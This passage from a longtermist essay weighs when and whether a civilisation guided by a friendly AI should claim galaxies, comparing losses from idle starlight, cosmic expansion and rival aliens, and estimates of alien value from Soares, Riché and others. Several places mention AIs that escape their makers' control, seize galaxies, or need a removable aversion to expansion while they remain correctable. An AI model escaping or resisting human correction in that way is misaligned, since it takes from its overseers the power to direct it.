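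A better answer is that the reply depends on nearly perfect insulation. A civilisation that computes now and lets its waste heat escape into the sky through an ordinary radiator loses the extra computation it could have got from that heat by waiting. Suppose waiting would make each joule 350,000 times as useful. A civilisation that leaked more than about three millionths of its stored energy by computing early would then lose more computation later than it gained now. Bennett and colleagues mention the limits of insulation as an open problem, and say that a more realistic model of the expanding universe might overturn both sides' conclusions. Their reply shows that early use doesn't have to reduce the later total, but it doesn't show that anyone could achieve this in practice.

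### What is left for an AI that gathers now and spends later

Both sides support gathering resources early. According to Bennett, burning stars are about the worst use of negentropy, because they radiate their heat into space that nobody controls. A civilisation that wanted to compute as much as possible would therefore have even more reason to take control of matter quickly, including cold, inert matter that looks worthless.

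The reply weakens the case for leaving everything unused. A friendly AI can't truthfully tell people that physics requires them to wait a trillion years, since they could start using part of a galaxy and, with good enough insulation, lose nothing. Hanson adds in *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that computers waste less negentropy per operation when they run slowly, which is a reason to start soon and run them slowly. He also thinks a civilisation would have to stay fairly active to watch for attacks.

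People deliberating for a few thousand or even a million years don't need the aestivation argument, however, because most of the energy will still be there afterwards.

### Idle burning compared with a rival's advance

The table compares these losses with the loss from launching late. The rule of thumb derived earlier puts that loss at about 3 parts in a billion for each year of delay when rivals are a billion light years apart and expand at nearly the speed of light. The last column shows how long each of the other losses would take to equal the loss from launching one year late.

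| Cause of loss | Share lost per year | Time to equal one year of rivals' advance |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals a billion light years apart, before we launch | 3 in a billion | 1 year |
| Cosmic expansion, before we launch | 1 in 5 billion | 15 years |
| The Sun burning, if people can only collect its light | 1 in 6 billion | 18 years |
| The Sun burning, if people can fuse all its hydrogen | 1 in 70 billion | 210 years |
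| Gas escaping from a large galaxy, high estimate | 4 in a trillion | 750 years |
| A galaxy's stars burning, if people can use the spin of black holes | 3 in 100 trillion | 90,000 years |

With the best of these engines, then, a galaxy could stand idle for about 90,000 years before it lost as large a share of its energy as the share of territory we would lose by launching one year late. Postponing the launch wouldn't prevent this loss, since unclaimed stars burn just as fast. If the choice is between debating before or after the launch, wasted starlight is a reason to launch first, because a probe that has arrived can at least start collecting some of it.

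The comparison depends heavily on what people will be able to build. Those who could only ever collect starlight would lose it about as fast as cosmic expansion takes galaxies out of reach. Without rivals, they would gain little from claiming a galaxy early unless the probe used the light. The rates hold only for waits much shorter than the lives of stars. Over a trillion years, a civilisation that relied on fusion would lose most of its fuel if it left the stars burning, while one that could use any kind of matter would lose less than 1% of it to starlight.

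None of the rows includes the chance that the AI loses a galaxy altogether while people are deciding. Even a one-in-a-billion risk each year would be some 30,000 times as large as the loss in the bottom row, so an AI with good engines should worry much more about keeping its galaxies than about the light they give off. The figure for rivals assumes that they exist, that they set out when we do, and that a galaxy is worth nothing once aliens have it.

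## Whether it is worse if aliens get the space

If aliens take a galaxy, all its value is lost only if they would do nothing valuable with it. If they would fill it with lives as good as those people would have chosen, a friendly AI would gain nothing by getting there first, so competition from aliens would be no reason to hurry.

### What a claim adds

Let V be the value of our use of a region, A the value of the aliens' use, and q the chance that aliens would take the region if we didn't. The gain from claiming it is

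G = V − qA,

if we count a region that nobody takes as worth nothing. People who value wilderness would count it as worth something. Both V and A are measured by what humans would want on reflection, so A may be low even if the aliens are delighted with the result.

When a rival reaches a galaxy because we set off late, q is 1. The table shows how the loss from a year's delay then depends on A, assuming rivals are a billion light years apart and expand at nearly light speed.

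| Aliens' use compared with ours | Gain from claiming the galaxy | Share of our territory's value lost per year of delay |
|---|---|---|
| As good | None | None |
| Half as good | Half its value | 1 in 660 million |
| Worthless | Its full value | 1 in 330 million |
| As bad as ours would be good | Twice its value | 1 in 165 million |

If an AI claims a galaxy and never uses it, V is zero and the formula gives a gain of −qA. Keeping the aliens out forever does harm if they would have used the galaxy well, and does good if they would have filled it with misery.

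If we are alone, it doesn't matter how well aliens would use the space, because every galaxy we left would stay empty. Even a modest chance of being alone accounts for most of the galaxies we can expect to get, so good aliens would weaken the case for hurrying much more than the case for expanding at all.

### Values that depend on being human

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that we should prefer human settlement to alien settlement. They admit that we can only guess whether aliens would be kinder or more cooperative than people. But what we would want on reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to want the same things. Whoever settles space will have powerful tools for getting what they want, so the difference in values matters.

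The argument has some force even for people who expect human settlement to go badly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz imagine Ana, who thinks human settlement would do more harm than good, and Chris, who thinks the opposite. To add invented numbers to their example, suppose there is a 50% chance that aliens would take the space if humans died out. Ana rates human settlement at −1 and alien settlement at −2, so she expects −1 whether or not humans survive and no longer has a reason to prefer that they die out. Chris rates human settlement at 1 and alien settlement at 0.5, so for him human survival adds 0.75 instead of 1. Someone evenly torn between the two views would put the gain from human survival at zero if they ignored aliens, and at about 0.38 if they took them into account.

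A claim-first AI could give Ana a better result than either outcome by holding the galaxies and never using them. She would then get zero instead of −1.

There is little evidence about how humans compare with alien species. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (2025), by Maxime Riché, collects several earlier attempts at the comparison. Anthony DiGiovanni points out that humans are the only example we have. We have extended moral concern from the tribe to strangers and partly to animals, but we have also committed genocides, built factory farms and shown more planned aggression than is usual for a primate. He adds that beings with values unrelated to ours would create less of both what we consider good and what we consider bad. Brian Tomasik thinks humans are probably kinder than a random alien species, because humans happen to value kindness and another species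 would probably value something else. But he also suggests that minds modelled on ours might suffer more, in ways we would recognise as suffering.

Tomasik's argument is a fair reason to expect A to be lower than V, because both are measured by human values after reflection, but it is much harder to say how much lower. The argument would be circular if it were meant to show that humans are better by some neutral standard.

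### How much Soares thinks would be lost

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* (2022), the AI alignment researcher Nate Soares tried to put numbers on the difference. He ranks four futures for our part of the universe, from best to worst: humans with friendly superintelligent AI, humans who somehow never build superintelligence, a random alien species with its own friendly AI, and an unfriendly AI built by humans. He expects a big drop in value at each step.

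Soares guesses that an alien future would be much better than an empty universe but "orders of magnitude" worse than one run by humans of ordinary intelligence. He guesses that this human future would in turn be orders of magnitude worse than one with a friendly superintelligence. If each gap is a factor of at least 100, a galaxy used by aliens is worth at most a ten-thousandth of the same galaxy used by humans with a friendly superintelligence, so claiming it first gains almost all of its value.

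He also sorts outcomes into seven categories. For humans who never build superintelligence, he puts the chance that evolved aliens eventually take over at 50%, the chance that an unfriendly alien-built AI does at 30%, and the chance that humans stay in control at 20%. Combining these gives the following odds:

| Outcome | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | 1 | 3% |
| Weak utopia | 5 | 15% |
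| "Pretty good" | 7 | 21% |
| "Meh", with conscious minds | 5 | 15% |
| "Meh", without conscious minds | 14 | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | 1 | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | about 0 | under 0.5% |

These odds fit badly with the ranking. If a strong utopia is close to the best possible future, a 3% chance of one alone makes the whole mixture worth about 3% of the best, which is only about 30 times worse. Soares calls his numbers off-the-cuff and expects some of them to be inconsistent. On the reading most favourable to aliens, they produce all the utopias, each utopia is nearly perfect and everything else is worth little. Even then, their use of a galaxy would be worth only a little over a third of ours, so most of the galaxy's value would be lost if they took it.

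Much of Soares's pessimism comes from doubt that aliens would be conscious. He puts the odds that many advanced alien species are sentient at between one to two and one to three, and gives about a one in four chance that his thinking on the subject contains a huge mistake. To show that effective planning doesn't require experience, he imagines a machine that tries random actions and resets time until it gets the outcome it was set to produce. The machine would be extremely good at reaching its goal without having a thought. Soares believes human consciousness is an accident of our evolution, but he doesn't explain the theory behind this belief. Someone who thinks any mind able to reflect on itself is conscious could reasonably put A much higher.

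Soares also argues that his values are complicated. Caring about every kind of mind, including very strange ones, involves many separate requirements for the future, and another species would be unlikely to share all of them. He denies that this favours humans unfairly. He says that caring about aliens for their own sake is a human value, and that we should keep it even if the aliens don't care about us.

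Soares would still rather meet aliens than be alone, even though we would get fewer galaxies. He thinks contact would enrich both sides, and that fairness to other species may turn out to be one of our deepest values. If he is right, A is higher for the first galaxies an alien civilisation gets than for the last. But he would not divide everything equally. If we ended up with three times as much as our neighbours, he probably wouldn't give them a third of ours to even things out.

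### Riché's case for indifference

Riché argues in a series of essays that it may make little difference whether we settle space at all, because other civilisations would take most of what we left (so q is high) and would do about as much good with it (so A is close to V).

*Other Civilizations Would Recover 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* gives 84% as its best estimate of q and 64% as a more cautious one. The cautious estimate comes from Finnveden's 2019 model, in which a civilisation like ours gets 5% of the reachable universe and 36% of that share would otherwise have stayed empty. Riché obtained the 84% figure by measuring areas, in pixels, on a graph from simulations that Tristan Cook published in 2022.

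Both estimates depend on a disputed view about decisions. Under causal decision theory, an agent counts only what its action brings about, while under evidential decision theory it counts whatever its action is a sign of. If the universe is large enough to contain exact copies of us, they will do whatever we do, so on the evidential view our decision to settle space is a sign that they will all settle it too. There are more copies of us in universes where civilisations are common, so those universes count for more in the decision. Under plain causal decision theory, Riché finds that q is at most 1% with Finnveden's model and at most 50% with Cook's.

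Aliens might also arrive much later than we would have. Riché deducts about 6% for the fuel that stars would burn in the meantime, which lowers the best estimate to 79%. A later species on Earth could take some of the space instead, since the planet should stay habitable for another one to two billion years. But if that species started expanding 500 million years from now, and fast rivals were a billion light years apart, it would get only an eighth of the territory we could have had.

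Riché argues that if we know of nothing that makes humanity unusual, we should expect its civilisation to produce about as much value per galaxy as the average one, which would put A close to V. The distant future is so uncertain that we may learn very little about a civilisation from knowing who its ancestors were. If A equals V, the gain from settling our whole territory is only 16% of its value when q is 84%, and there is no gain from settling a galaxy on a contested border, where q is 1.

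One critic asked why an alien civilisation should have exactly the value, V, that an Earth-originating one has at present. People could raise or lower our civilisation's value if they worked hard at it, so it seems arbitrary to assign aliens V rather than one of these other figures. Riché replied that the choice doesn't matter much as long as the figures differ by less than 1%, but conceded that the difference may grow as people become surer of what their actions will do, for instance if they are choosing the values of the first superintelligent AI. That concession matters a great deal here, because a friendly AI makes the long-term effects of human choices far more predictable than they are today.

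### Selection for expansion

Competition might give Riché a better argument. If only certain kinds of civilisation spread widely, those that meet in space should resemble one another more than we would expect from their home planets. Buhler's *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* distinguishes two ways this could happen. Civilisations that want to expand end up with more territory than those that don't, and within each civilisation the groups keenest to expand gradually gain control. He thinks the competition within a civilisation is much more powerful, unless the civilisation fixes its values before that competition can change them.

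One commenter thinks both effects are weak and says the people now competing to control advanced AI seem only a little greedier for power than average. Buhler replies that the race for space has hardly begun. He imagines one group that wants only to expand and another that wants to expand safely. If they compete openly, the careful group falls behind. If its members join the other group to restrain it, they get pushed out or learn to keep quiet.

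If he is right and selection is strong everywhere, A would be close to V, but mainly because V had fallen. Our descendants would care about little except spreading, so it would hardly matter whether they or equally single-minded aliens got a galaxy. A friendly AI that kept its purpose could prevent this among our descendants. V would then stay high while A fell, making it more important to claim galaxies first. Strong selection is therefore a reason for indifference only if people expect their own AI to lose its purpose.

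Another commenter doubts that selection would make civilisations so alike. Values formed by evolution and culture may fall within a fairly narrow range, but AIs that have escaped their makers' control could have almost any values.

### Galaxies controlled by an AI that serves nobody

The aliens who claimed a region of space may have died out long ago, or lost control of the machines that now run it. Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with unfriendly AI.

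This creates an asymmetry even if aliens are just like us. Before either side builds advanced AI, both might face the same chance of losing control of it, and Riché's comparison of averages is reasonable. Once a friendly AI exists on Earth, our side has escaped that danger, while any rival we meet may not have. Let m be the share of rival territory controlled by AIs that serve nobody, and A₀ the value of what aliens do when they are in charge. If the unfriendly AIs produce nothing of value, the gain from claiming a contested galaxy is

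G = V − (1 − m)A₀.

| Use by aliens who are in charge, compared with ours | No unfriendly AI | A third of rival territory | Two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| As good | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| Half as good | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| Worthless | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of V. If Soares's guess of a third is right, claiming a galaxy that would otherwise go to a rival gains a third of its full value, even if every alien species is as good as ours. But his guess is a share of civilisations, and the formula uses a share of territory. The two could differ, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then stayed at home would take no galaxies.

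Unfriendly AI could also make the space it takes worse than empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz suggest that it might create many digital minds as tools and not care about their welfare. If a third of rival territory were as bad as our use of it would be good, and aliens used the rest as well as we would, the gain would rise to two thirds of V. Soares thinks most unfriendly AIs would not produce anything that bad. He is about 90% confident that fewer than one in a hundred randomly chosen superintelligent AIs would be conscious, though this is weaker evidence about the minds they might build as tools.

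By the same reasoning, an unfriendly AI from Earth would do harm by taking galaxies that decent aliens could have used. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* suggests giving early AI systems an active preference against settling space. People could remove that preference once they were confident that the AI was friendly, provided it still accepted correction.

The value of alien use also affects how long a delay is worth accepting for the sake of safety. With rivals a billion light years apart, reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point was worth about 3.3 million years. That figure doesn't change if aliens are good, provided that they would take our whole territory if we died out. They would then make good use of the space in either case, so extinction and delay become less costly by the same proportion. But if the danger is an unfriendly AI that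 would take the galaxies for itself and keep the aliens out, the acceptable delay is

t = D / (300 × (1 − A/V)).

If aliens are half as good as we are, this comes to 6.7 million years. The better the aliens are, the less people should rush to build an AI that might turn out unfriendly.

### Influence after civilisations meet

Each side may also change how it uses its territory once they meet. In *What Is At Stake?*, Hanson argues that people exaggerate when they say all the value in the universe depends on humanity. If his model of expanding civilisations is right, aliens will control nearly everything within a billion years, and many of them will presumably find their lives worth living. He expects our descendants to meet aliens in a billion years, give or take a factor of ten. How they live until then would still depend on us, as would our influence on the hundreds or more civilisations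 we may eventually meet, and Hanson wants humanity to become "worthy of emulating".

Influence on other civilisations could be worth as much as territory. If 100 civilisations had equal shares of the universe, and our example or persuasion made what each of the other 99 does more valuable by 1% of what our own territory is worth, the total gain would be 99% of our territory's worth. A civilisation that had thought carefully about how to live might be better placed to have this influence than one that had only hurried to claim space.

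But others must find our example attractive, or at least useful, and we know nothing about what would attract them. A large territory might help by giving us something to bargain with. Time is also limited, because the expansion of space will eventually cut off contact. Two civilisations a billion light years apart today could exchange signals for only about the next 50 billion years. Hanson says there is strong evidence that aliens are coming, but it depends on disputed assumptions about how life evolves. If they never come, only the galaxies we settle matter.

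### Trading instead of racing

Soares doesn't expect serious wars between expanding civilisations. He thinks both would have reached the limits of technology by the time they met, that neither could easily destroy the other, and that both would gain more from trade than from fighting. He expects this even with aliens who would happily kill us if they could.

Trade at the border would come too late to prevent a race to reach it. If two civilisations start together and both expand at a fraction f of light speed, our frontier first sees the other when it has covered a share

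2f / (1 + f)

of the distance to the border where they will meet. At half the speed of light, that is two thirds of the way. At 99% it is 99.5%, and by then both sides have taken nearly everything between them.

Trade could change how each side uses what it has. Soares says that if aliens were about to wipe out a younger species inside their own territory, we should trade for its protection instead of fighting for it. Such deals could require little from us. If the aliens' territory is the same size as ours and its present use is worth nothing to us, we could give them 1% of our galaxies and still gain, as long as they made theirs worth more than 1% of V per galaxy to us in return. If bargains like this are likely, A is higher than the aliens' own preferences would suggest, and losing the race to a galaxy matters less.

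For this to work, each side must be able to defend what it keeps and must want something the other can supply. Each must also check that the other keeps its promises, which is hard when a promise concerns minds hundreds of millions of light years behind the border. A civilisation known for making concessions to prevent cruelty could also attract threats of cruelty. Riché lists a related worry, that other civilisations might attack what we value in order to gain an advantage in a conflict.

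### Restraint without contact

Civilisations that never exchange a message might still avoid an expensive race if they reason alike. Picture two of them approaching the same belt of galaxies, worth 100 units. Either could burn resources worth 40 to go faster, which would win it the whole belt if the other held back. These are the results for one side:

| | The other holds back | The other burns |
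|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 50 | 0 |
| We burn | 60 | 10 |

Burning gives the better result whatever the other side does, so a causal reasoner burns. If both do, each ends up with 10 instead of 50. Now let p be the probability that the other side makes the same choice as we do. For an evidential reasoner, holding back is worth 50p, and burning is worth

10p + 60(1 − p) = 60 − 50p.

Holding back is better if p is above 0.6. The two sides don't have to communicate, but each must think it fairly likely that the other's reasoning resembles its own.

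The general idea is called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL). *Implications of ECL* credits it to a 2017 paper by Oesterheld, who called it multiverse-wide superrationality. In a big enough universe, many agents may reason as we do but want different things. If we give some weight to their values in our territory, that is evidence that they give some weight to ours in theirs, even if no signal could pass between us.

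This requires more than trade does. A civilisation has to accept evidential reasoning, believe that enough others reason in a similar way, and have some idea of what those others want. It also has to act on its conclusion even when a rival might be taking advantage of it. Soares is sceptical of a related idea, bargains between different possible worlds. He guesses that, after allowing for the overhead of bargaining, each side would keep what it could get. This restraint would also fail with rivals like Carlsmith's Locusts, who want to burn resources.

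Riché's high estimates of q depend on evidential reasoning too. Someone who accepts them because our choices count for our copies should also take this kind of cooperation seriously. A strict causal reasoner can dismiss both the estimates and the cooperation, and then has a lower q and more reason to settle space.

Even where cooperation works, it doesn't require either civilisation to stay at home. If both did, the belt of galaxies would stay empty and neither would get its 50 units. By this reasoning, each does best if it expands without burning resources for extra speed and accepts the border where the two frontiers meet.
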